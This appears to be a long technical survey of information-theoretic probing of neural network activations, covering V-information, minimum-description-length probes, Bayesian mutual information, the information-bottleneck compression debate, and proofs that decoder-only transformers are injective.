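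For a balanced yes/no label, an example has a pointwise value of 0.85 bits if the probe gives the true label a probability of 90%. If the probe gives it only 10%, the value is −2.3 bits, because ignoring the activation would have produced a better prediction for that example. With nine examples of the first kind for every one of the second, the V-information is the average, 0.53 bits.

Researchers mostly use this measure to find examples that are hard or mislabelled and to check which parts of an input a model relies on. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applies it to SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The language model T5 could extract 0.969 bits about the answer from the full sentence pairs and 0.289 bits from only the words the two sentences share. In a dataset of offensive tweets, another model extracted 0.649 bits from the whole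 tweet and 0.563 bits from a list of offensive words alone. A classifier could therefore do well on that dataset by detecting offensive words, without learning much else about hate speech.

Often the question is how much an activation adds to something simpler, B, such as a fixed vector for the word. The conditional V-information is

I_V(R→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

Conditional probing estimates how much usable information an activation adds to a baseline, such as the word itself. It compares a probe that receives the baseline vector followed by zeros with one that receives the baseline vector followed by the activation. Probing the activation and the baseline separately can miss this added information. For example, an activation might record a word's part of speech only when it isn't the word's usual one. Most words have their usual tag most of the time, so the activation alone predicts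 worse than the word does, and subtracting the word's score from the activation's gives a negative result. But a probe given both would predict much better than a probe given only the word.

The two signs show how conditional probing differs from an ordinary comparison. Let R₁ be the baseline and R₂ the activation. Neither carries any information about the label by itself, so an ordinary comparison gives 0 bits for any kind of probe. Conditional probing gives 1 bit if the probes have one hidden layer. It still gives 0 bits with linear probes, because no weighted sum of the two signs predicts the label.

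Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline. Their part-of-speech results appeared in the previous section. These are the results in bits for four other properties:

| Property | Ordinary comparison, layer 1 | Ordinary comparison, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
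| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang's guess that the first layer leads because of word identity seems right for fine-grained parts of speech, where the lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01. For dependency labels it only shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13, so most of that lead has another cause. In the upper layers of RoBERTa, a later twelve-layer variant of BERT, conditional probing shows that the only part-of-speech information that fades is the part already available from the word vector. The ordinary comparison suggests that part-of-speech information fades in general.

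In the sentiment row, the estimate falls from 0.18 bits for the ordinary value to 0.17 for the conditional one. A probe that receives both vectors could ignore the baseline, so the true conditional value can't be lower than the ordinary one. The fall must come from estimation error or rounding, and other differences of 0.01 bits in the table are no more reliable.

### Charging for the labels

V-information measures how well the best probe in V predicts, but not how many labelled examples it took to find that probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted to measure that too. They imagined that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If Alice and Bob share a probe q, sending a label takes −log₂ q(y|r) bits, which is the cross-entropy loss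 on that example. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

The online code includes this cost without ever transmitting the weights. Alice and Bob agree on an untrained probe, a training procedure and a division of the data into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S. Alice sends the first block with no model, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the next block, and continue to the end. The total is

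L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q_i(labels in block i+1 | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S−1

where q_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code, and one that needs half the data before it predicts well gives a long code, even if both end with the same accuracy.

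Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels from the two-sign example and sends the first ten at 1 bit each. If those ten include all four combinations of signs and a hidden-layer probe learns the rule from them, she needs almost no bits for the other 990 labels. With a linear probe she needs about 1,000 bits or more, because the probe can learn only accidental patterns from a small sample. Now suppose the data contain 500 distinct words, each with its own random yes/no tag. With any probe, she needs about 1 bit to send a word's tag the first time the word appears, because nothing about the other words helps predict it.

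Voita and Titov tested this with ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's control task. They used about 950,000 training words with 45 tags, and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths below are in thousands of bits. Without a model, the labels would take about 5,100.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
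| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to send. The higher accuracy is expected. A word's vector fully determines its random tag but not always its real tag, because some words can take more than one. The code is longer because it has to encode a long table of arbitrary tags. Code length measures how regular the relation between activations and labels is, which can differ from how much the activations ultimately reveal about the labels. Voita and Titov's claim that the code is correct here and accuracy is not therefore seems too strong.

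A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. Its total code lengths were similar to the first method's. For real tags it kept 33 to 75 units in each of the probe's last two layers, compared with 137 to 481 for random tags. Code length was more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 on the real task, but not the ranking by code length. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

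Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the first layer's accuracy was 97.8% in the trained network and 95.7% in the random one, a small difference given that the random network has learned nothing about combining words. The code length was 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily miss how much harder the labels are to learn from the random network.

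Code length still depends on the choice of probe and training method, as Hewitt and colleagues pointed out, and on the size of the dataset. Pimentel and Cotterell objected that the total code length grows without limit as examples are added, so it doesn't converge to any measure of information. Dividing by the number of labels mostly solves this, because if training eventually finds the best probe in V, the average code length per label approaches H_V(Y|R). But the extra bits needed while the probe is learning then vanish from the average, and measuring them was the reason for using the code.

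Researchers still use description-length probes on language models, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, developed the idea into a general account of what a reader with limited time can learn from data. They consider all programs P that run within a time limit and pick the one with the smallest value of

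length of P in bits + average of log₂ (1/P(X))

The length of the selected program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that a limited reader can learn from it. The other term is the part that remains unpredictable. For a neural network, they estimate epiplexity roughly as the area under the training-loss curve above its final level. Voita and Titov had similarly computed a probe's description length by subtracting the fully trained probe's cross-entropy on the data from the length of the online code.

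Finzi and colleagues also proved an exact version of the encryption argument using secure pseudorandom generators. Such a generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. The Shannon entropy of the string is only the length of the seed. But for a reader limited to polynomial running time, the string has almost as many unpredictable bits as it has digits, and almost no structure to learn. The theorem holds only if such generators exist, which most cryptographers assume but nobody has proved.

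### Readers with few examples

Pimentel and Cotterell thought that restricting probes to linear ones was arbitrary and restricted the data instead. Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over the parameters of a probe, updates it on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples, and predicts by averaging over the parameters that remain plausible. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | R, d_N)

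Each term on the right is a cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the agent gives to the true label, weighted by the true frequency of each case. If the average were weighted by the agent's own probabilities instead, an agent that was confidently wrong would get credit for being confident.

In one of their examples, two variables are independent, but the agent initially believes that they tend to match. If each is a fair coin, the agent gives a match a probability of 2/3 before it has seen any data. Its cross-entropy when predicting one coin is 1 bit without seeing the other and 1.085 bits after seeing it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. The mutual information is 0, and so is the V-information for any V, because the best predictor in V would ignore the other coin, which the agent hasn't yet learned to do.

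Their counterexample to the data-processing inequality uses a simpler function than decryption. Suppose R is a count with an average of 10, and the label is "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R − 10))). When R is 12, this probability is 0.88. An agent that knows the formula but not the average, and considers 8, 10 and 12 equally likely averages, would predict 0.79. If someone first subtracts 10 from every count, the agent gets the value 2 and can predict 0.88. Subtracting 10 is invertible and leaves the mutual information unchanged, but the agent no longer has to learn the average from examples. A pretrained language model helps a probe in a similar way, since the model's weights contain the results of training on a large amount of text.

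Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on anywhere from one labelled example to an entire corpus, with 50 runs for each task in each of four languages. Each run used a randomly chosen probe with up to two hidden layers and trained it on activations from BERT and two related models (RoBERTa and ALBERT), on fastText vectors, and on a fixed random vector for each word. The fastText and random vectors both identify the word, so their mutual information with the part of speech is the same. In English, the results for random vectors slowly approached those for fastText as the data grew, which V-information alone wouldn't have revealed. English part-of-speech information was easiest to extract from ALBERT. With very few examples of English dependency labels, the values were negative for all three language models but positive for fastText. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, because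 the language models' activations have many more coordinates for a probe to fit by accident.

For these probes, Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable set of parameters, because averaging over all possible parameter settings of a neural network, as a full Bayesian agent would, is too hard. In practice, this means training an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights, so their results are close to an ordinary learning curve, measured in bits. Under suitable conditions, the curve converges to V-information as the number of examples grows, where V is the set of predictors that the prior allows. If V contains the true probabilities, this limit equals the mutual information. Limiting the data still requires choosing V, because the architecture and the prior also determine what the agent can learn and how fast.

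### Which reader to choose

The main objection to all of these measures is that they depend on V, which a researcher can choose. That choice can change rankings as well as absolute values. For example, a single reading that agrees with the label 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits, which both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer can extract. The two-sign activation yields 0 bits to linear probes but 1 bit to probes with a hidden layer, so it ranks below the single reading with the first kind of probe and above it with the second. Two researchers using different probes could therefore publish opposite conclusions about which activation is more informative without either making a mistake.

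Hewitt and colleagues decline to say which V is correct. They treat V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, which the researcher should choose for reasons outside the probing experiment. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, go further and call the choice "a crucial design freedom". They use V-information to compare layers of different networks, measuring how well maps from V can reconstruct one layer's activations from another's. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the similarity was always highest for general linear maps with a constant term, lower for rotations with rescaling, and lowest for rotations alone. Whether two layers are similar therefore depends on which differences between them the researcher chooses to count.

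A stronger reply is that V should match a reader that already exists. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed that a probe should have the same architecture as the part of the network that reads the activations. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that combine information from different words. An attention head uses a key matrix and a query matrix to compute a weight for every pair of words. Their probe has the same form, but they trained new matrices for it so that the weights would identify the sentence's syntax tree, the diagram of which word depends on which.

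An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT's activations, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. A more restricted probe, with identical key and query matrices as in some earlier work, extracted only 23 bits. The 5-bit difference shows how much the choice of V can matter. One reason to prefer the higher figure here is that real attention heads don't have the restriction. The probe extracted much less from an untrained network with BERT's architecture, so the trained models had learned to put the trees in a form that an attention head could use.

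A model may be able to extract information from its activations without doing so. When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own frozen attention heads in place of the trained probe, no head produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. Several heads might extract the syntax together, or BERT might not use the information at all. The rest of the network could extract at least as much as any single head, because the next layer has many heads and a feed-forward network, and more layers follow it.

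The reply is most convincing when the reader is a particular tool. Someone who plans to monitor a model with a linear probe that flags false statements has no use for mutual information that only a larger network could extract. Even then, V has to match the tool in detail. On the two signs, a linear probe trained on cross-entropy extracts 0 bits. A monitor that only checks whether R₁ + R₂ − 1 is positive, and then reports how often the label is +1 in each case, extracts 0.31 bits. Both use a weighted sum of the signs, but the monitor turns it into probabilities differently.

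Frey and Ethayarajh applied the same reasoning to language models reading ordinary text. They asked whether product descriptions on Etsy, an online marketplace, had become easier for AI shopping agents to use. They had GPT-5-mini select products, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict those selections with and without the descriptions. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information in the descriptions rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. They found little or no change in a study with human readers. A single measure for all readers couldn't have shown this difference between AI and human readers.

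Matching V to the reader doesn't help when nobody knows who the reader will be. Suppose a company wants to remove a person's sex from a set of activations before publishing them. Showing that linear probes extract 0 bits would give little assurance, since someone with a slightly larger network might extract everything, as in the two-sign example. Only zero mutual information guarantees that no reader can extract anything about sex, so Shannon's measure, which assumes an unlimited reader, is the right one for this purpose.

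## The view that layers compress their input: the information bottleneck

Information-bottleneck researchers want to know how much information an activation, R, contains about the input, X, as well as about the label. They expect a well-trained network to lose most of the information about the input and keep only what is needed to predict the label. To check this, they need the mutual information between the input and the activation, I(X;R), and most of the problems with this view come from that quantity.

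### The objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method of summarising data. The best summary R of an input X is the one that minimises

I(X;R) − β·I(R;Y)

β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for one bit about the label. Suppose X is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns (12 bits), and the pattern determines a balanced yes/no label. An activation that copies the pattern scores 12 − β, one that records only the label scores 1 − β, and one that is always the same scores 0. Lower scores are better, so the best possible activation records only the label if β is above 1 and nothing if β is below 1.

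Statisticians call the label-only activation a minimal sufficient statistic. It is sufficient because it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, and minimal because it keeps nothing more. When the input only makes some labels more likely than others, the best summary is usually a compromise, which satisfies

p(r|x) ∝ p(r) · 2^(−β·D(p(y|x)‖p(y|r)))

where D is the KL divergence in bits. An input is most likely to get a value of R whose label probabilities resemble its own, and two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same treatment.

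In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the information bottleneck to deep networks. By the data-processing inequality, neither I(X;R) nor I(R;Y) can rise from one layer to the next, and they suggested that training brings each layer close to the best trade-off between the two. The idea was attractive because it might explain why large networks generalise to new data even though they could memorise their training data. A layer that has discarded the accidental details of its inputs can't use those details to memorise examples. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (Alomrani, 2021) also cites a statistical result in favour of compression. The error of estimating mutual information from m examples has a bound proportional to |R|·log m/√m, where |R| is the number of values R can take, so removing one bit from R halves the bound.

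### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a network small enough to examine completely. The network took 12 binary digits, representing 12 points on a sphere, and predicted a yes/no label that stays the same when the sphere rotates. The input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and all but the last used the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

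To measure information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal intervals, so that a layer's activation became a list of interval numbers. They then counted how many of the 4,096 patterns produced each list. The pattern determines the list, so the information the list carries about the pattern equals the entropy of the list. It is 12 bits if every pattern has its own list, and 1 bit if half the patterns share one list and half share another. "Compression" in this experiment therefore means that more patterns share the same list.

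Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer as a point in the information plane, with input information on the horizontal axis and label information on the vertical axis, and followed the points through training. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights. During the fitting phase, which lasted for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. During the rest of the 10,000 epochs, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase, the layers slowly lost information about the input.

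Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. Early in training, the updates from different batches mostly point in the same direction. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches were much larger than the average update, so the weights moved almost at random among settings that fitted the data. They argued that this movement removes information that isn't needed to predict the label, and believed it was largely why deep networks don't overfit. They also found that the trained layers came very close to satisfying the equation above, each with its own β.

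One of their own results fits this poorly. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression.

### Networks that did not compress

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first presented in 2018, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) replicated the result, then repeated the experiment with ReLU in place of tanh. ReLU, the more common function, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its outputs have no upper limit, so they used 100 equal intervals up to the largest value seen during training. The input information now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in a larger network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. For this network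 they used a kernel estimate, which treats each activation as a small Gaussian cloud instead of assigning it to an interval. The tanh layers compressed, while the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer, whose units were not ReLUs.

A model with a single unit shows why. The unit multiplies its input, a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1, by a weight w and applies tanh, and the result is sorted into one of the 30 intervals. The information in the interval number is 2.6 bits when w is 0.1, because the outputs occupy only a few intervals around zero. It rises to 4.9 bits when w is 1 and falls to 2.0 bits when w is 10. When w is 100, it is 1.2 bits, because nearly every output is close to −1 or +1 and the interval reveals little more than the input's sign. Yet tanh is invertible, so with unlimited precision the output always determines the input. Weights usually grow during training,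 so a tanh network seems to gain information and then lose it. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero and the rest spread over more intervals as the weight grows.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the weight updates causes compression, as had been proposed. They removed the randomness by training on the whole dataset at every step, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Even if random wandering makes the weights as varied as possible across training runs, it doesn't follow that the weights from any one run leave the input as uncertain as possible.

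Compression also did not reliably accompany good generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted. Linear networks, for which the information can be calculated exactly if some added noise is assumed, never compressed, whether they generalised well or badly. In one linear experiment, only 30 of the 100 inputs mattered for the task. Information about the other 70 eventually fell while the network was fitting the useful ones, but the total information about the input did not fall. This seems to me the most useful finding for the original idea, because it shows that a network can discard irrelevant information without a visible compression phase in the total.

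The argument continued on the conference's public review site. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) report in *Information Bottleneck* that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression.

### Intervals that follow the activations

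Fixed intervals have a disadvantage for ReLU networks. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If the intervals are wide enough for the largest values, a layer with much smaller activations may have all of them fall into the lowest interval. They therefore chose new intervals for each layer and epoch, each containing the same number of distinct values. They also tried a kernel estimate with noise scaled to the layer's largest activation.

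With these estimators, some ReLU networks did compress. The network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units and learned the 2017 task from 50 random starts. Some runs fitted after compressing, some only fitted, and in some the hidden layers hardly moved in the information plane. Averaged over all 50 runs, the ReLU layers showed no clear fitting or compression phase. Networks with several other activation functions that have no upper limit did compress on average, so compression doesn't require saturation. Adding a penalty on large weights also produced strong compression in ReLU networks. But compression correlated significantly with accuracy only in the output layer, not in the hidden layers. This is unsurprising, because an output layer that assigns high probability to the right class has few distinct outputs left.

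Because the adaptive intervals change at every epoch, a fall in the estimate could come from a change in the activations or in the intervals. Geiger (2020), who reviewed twenty such studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, considers these results particularly difficult to interpret.

### Networks with a limited number of activations

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by changing the network instead. They rounded each unit's output to one of 256 values during training, so the rounding was part of what the network computed. On the 2017 task, the 4,096 patterns are the whole population, and the information can be found exactly by counting. They trained each kind of network 50 times:

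| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting and compression, with a brief early compression | Fitting, no compression |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant, near the maximum | Fitting, little or no compression |

So some of the compression in the 2017 experiment was real, but it depends on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues argued. Sorting activations into 30 intervals greatly exaggerated the compression, since the exact values show that most of the tanh layers lost almost no information.

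When Lorenzen and colleagues returned to ordinary networks, their estimates rose as they increased the number of intervals from 30 to 100 to 256. In the tanh network, both phases remained visible wherever the layers could still be told apart. In the ReLU network with 30 intervals, a later layer sometimes seemed to have more information about the label than an earlier one, which is impossible for the true values. On MNIST, they found small compression phases in a ReLU network that narrowed to two units and was only about 90% accurate. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but the estimates for their hidden layers stayed at the maximum throughout training, even with rounding.

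Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and allowed each unit only two values. A layer of d units then has 2^d possible activations, and they calculated that simple counting is reliable for up to about 7 units with 800 examples and 10 units with 10,000. For wider layers, nearly every example produces a different activation, and the estimate approaches the logarithm of the number of examples whatever the true value is. They object that eight units with 256 values each would need about 10^35 examples. This is a serious problem for the rounded MNIST networks, but not for the exact results on the 2017 task, because Lorenzen and colleagues counted every possible input.

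Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks on the 2017 task and three sets of images, and they estimated information only in the narrower layers. Compression was common. In most of the networks they trained with a penalty on large weights, the input information ended at least 25% below its highest value. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer finished only slightly above 3.3 bits, which is the logarithm of ten, so its activations had probably collapsed to about one pattern per digit. (Their measure counts any fall from the peak as compression, even if the information was rising again at the end.)

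The relation between compression and accuracy varied across experiments. In one group of MNIST networks, the rank correlation between final input information and accuracy was −0.76, so the more compressed networks did better. The correlation was positive in a smaller network trained on images of clothing (+0.77) and in another group of MNIST networks (+0.78), where more compression went with lower accuracy. This second MNIST group included networks with a layer of only two binary units, which has four possible states and so can't distinguish ten digits. A low I(X;R) can mean that a layer has discarded irrelevant details or that it has lost information needed to identify the correct class.

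### Why the label axis is less troublesome

Of the twenty studies Geiger reviewed, six reported compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Many of these conflicts are only apparent, because the studies used different estimators and so measured different quantities under the same name. For a continuous input and an ordinary network without noise, I(X;R) is usually infinite. If one treats the dataset as the whole population, it stays at the logarithm of the number of examples. Any smaller value that changes during training therefore comes from the intervals used to bin the activations, or from noise that the analyst added.

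The layer's width can affect the estimate too. In a network with layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units, Schiemer and Ye found that the second 12-unit layer seemed to have more information about the input than the two-unit layer before it, which the data-processing inequality rules out. Twelve units have more possible combinations of intervals than two, so fewer inputs share the same combination.

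The label information I(R;Y) has a true value that is finite and no greater than H(Y), so an estimator at least has something to estimate. One can also check it against the network's accuracy. With M equally common classes and an error rate e,

I(R;Y) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e·log₂(M − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability e. Geiger describes an MNIST network with an accuracy of 96.93%, for which a kernel estimate put the label information in the last layer at about 1 bit. The formula gives at least 3.0 of the possible 3.3 bits, so the estimate was wrong, probably because the kernel was too wide. Nobody could have caught a similar mistake on the input axis this way.

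The label axis also has a subtler problem. In the 2017 tanh network, different input patterns almost certainly produced different activations from the start. In principle, each layer therefore always carried all 0.99 bits about the label, and the true label information did not rise during the fitting phase. The measured rise was in the information available to a reader who sees each unit's output only to within one-fifteenth. That quantity is closer to the previous section's usable information than to mutual information, so the fitting phase shows the more ordinary result that training makes the label easier to read from the activations.

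### Clusters of points

The same reasoning lets us interpret compression as a change in the geometry of the activations. Suppose 512 activations from four equally common classes are plotted in a plane with a grid over it. If every point has its own cell, the input estimate is 9 bits. If the points of each class gather in one cell, with a different cell for each class, the input estimate falls to 2 bits, which is also the label estimate. If all the points are in one cell, both estimates are zero. Geiger concludes that compression in the information plane usually reflects either the points forming clusters or the whole cloud shrinking.

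Shrinking activations may mean nothing, because dividing them all by 1,000 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged, even though the points may now share one cell. Clustering is more interesting. Goldfeld and colleagues found in 2019 that the estimated input information was low at the epochs when the activations were clustered, and that points of the same class moved much closer together during training than points of different classes. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) repeats this geometric interpretation in its summary of the dispute.

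Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, turned it into a theorem. Neural collapse is the tendency of the last hidden layer, late in training, to give all training examples of a class nearly the same activation. They divide the activations by their largest possible length, add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to make the information finite, and prove that

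I(X;R) − I(R;Y) ≤ (average squared distance from the class mean) / (2σ²)

The left side is the information about the input that has nothing to do with the label, and the bound is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This information must vanish as each class contracts to a point, but the bound also depends on the noise. With an average squared distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.7 bits if σ is 0.1 and 72 bits if σ is 0.01.

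They also proved, for a particular kind of network trained with a squared loss, that the time needed to fit the training data doesn't depend on the weight decay λ, a penalty on large weights, while the time that guarantees collapse is proportional to 1/λ. With a small penalty, collapse can therefore come long after fitting. Tighter classes are easier to separate, so this delay would explain grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on new examples long after it has memorised its training data.

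In their main experiment, a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 200 units learned MNIST from unusually large starting weights. With stronger weight decay, the classes contracted and the superfluous information fell earlier in training. To estimate the information, they reduced the variables to four dimensions and then used distances between neighbouring points. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, but HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence, showed the same overall pattern. The result fits the earlier finding by Chelombiev and colleagues that a penalty on large weights makes ReLU networks compress. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation for compression, because the 2017 network had no such penalty and still compressed, presumably through saturation.

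Training often draws the points of one class together, especially near the output and with weight decay, and this can help a network generalise. The evidence has not supported the stronger claim that networks generalise *because* they discard information about their inputs. Some networks are invertible by design, so they lose no information about their inputs, yet they perform very well. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer, so Alomrani argues that such a layer needn't be a bottleneck.

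Some researchers measure how well a decoder can reconstruct the input instead of estimating I(X;R). *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) trained a linear decoder for each layer of nine image classifiers to recover the patch of input that the layer had just processed. In seven of the nine networks, among layers that take input from more than one position at once, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all of it in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. Much of this fall comes from the architecture, since recoverability was lowest where a layer had few outputs relative to the variety of its inputs. Compared with random weights, trained weights gave higher recoverability in some networks and lower in others. A larger decoder can recover more, so these figures measure a form of usable information.

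## Whether hidden layers lose information at all

Suppose that a network never gives two different inputs the same activation. Anyone who knows the activation R can then, in principle, work out the input X, and with it everything that the input reveals about the label. The data-processing inequality holds with equality:

I(Y;R) = I(Y;X)

A layer keeps all the information the input X carries about a concept if different inputs have different activations, regardless of what the network has learned. Take a balanced set of true and false statements. The wording of a statement determines whether it is true, so X carries 1 bit about truth. A language model with random weights has learned no facts, but if it gives each statement its own activation, that activation also carries the full 1 bit. This is because mutual information measures what a reader could infer from the activation if they already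 knew which statements were true. If real networks also give different inputs different activations, mutual information cannot rank their layers or compare models, because every score is the same.

### The theorem for BERT

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT does behave this way. In their assumption, two of BERT's vectors can be equal only if they come from the same position in the same sentence. BERT is then invertible, so its vectors carry exactly as much information about the label as the sentence S:

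I(Y;BERT(S)) = I(Y;S)

BERT reads a sentence in both directions, so under this assumption even a single word's vector identifies the whole sentence.

They defended the assumption by pointing out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and that vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian would coincide with probability zero. This argument is weak because BERT doesn't draw its vectors at random. For example, a network whose weights are all zero has just as many vectors available, but it gives every sentence the same one.

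### A proof for decoder-only transformers

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a proof, though for a different architecture. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers such as GPT and Llama, in which a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the initial weights are random, with probability one any two different prompts within the context limit have different activations at the last token of the last layer. This remains true after any finite number of training steps.

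The proof fixes two prompts and varies the weights θ. Let D(θ) be the squared distance between the two last-token activations. Every part of the network is real-analytic, meaning a convergent power series describes it near any point, so D is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero. So if one choice of weights separates the two prompts, almost every choice does.

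A network with one unit and one weight w shows why the activation function matters. For the inputs 1 and 2, it outputs f(w) and f(2w), where f is the activation function. If f is tanh, the outputs are equal only at w = 0. If f is GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2, they are equal at w = 0 and near w = −0.51. If f is ReLU, they are equal for *every* negative w, because both are zero. ReLU is zero over a whole interval but not everywhere, which is impossible for a real-analytic function such as tanh or GELU.

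Nikolaou and colleagues then found, for each pair of prompts, weights that separate the two. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switching off all the layers leaves the last activation as a token vector plus a position vector, and those vectors can be chosen to be different. If the prompts differ only at an earlier position, one attention head can attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the weights that cause a collision between *any* two still form a set of measure zero.

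Nikolaou and colleagues proved that training cannot move a region of weights with volume into that set. A gradient step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Outside another set of measure zero, this map can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any. This holds for any choice of training batches.

The theorem requires real-analytic activation functions, step sizes between 0 and 1, and initial weights from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. (It also needs a width of at least four and one attention head per layer, which every practical model has.) Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use real-analytic activation functions. But several of these models differ from the one in the proof in other ways:

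- Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The choice of subnetwork is a hard switch, which is not analytic.
- Developers often start biases at exactly zero and normalisation scales at exactly one, so the full set of initial parameters has no density.
- The proof adds a learned vector for each position, whereas Llama and Mistral use rotary encoding, in which position affects only the attention weights. If a prompt is one token repeated, attention then averages identical vectors, so "yes" and "yes yes" get the same last-token activation whatever the weights. In practice a special start token at the front of the prompt removes this collision.

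The first two gaps look technical, and a revised proof could probably close them. The third is a real counterexample, though a harmless one.

### Which activations identify which text

The theorem covers only the last token's activation at the last layer. The model computes that activation from the full set of token vectors at any earlier layer, so each of those sets must also identify the prompt. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) treats the last token's vector at each layer separately. At any given layer, either some pair of prompts shares the same vector whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every prompt a different vector. The first case holds for the token embeddings, before any attention, because the last token's vector there contains no information about the earlier words.

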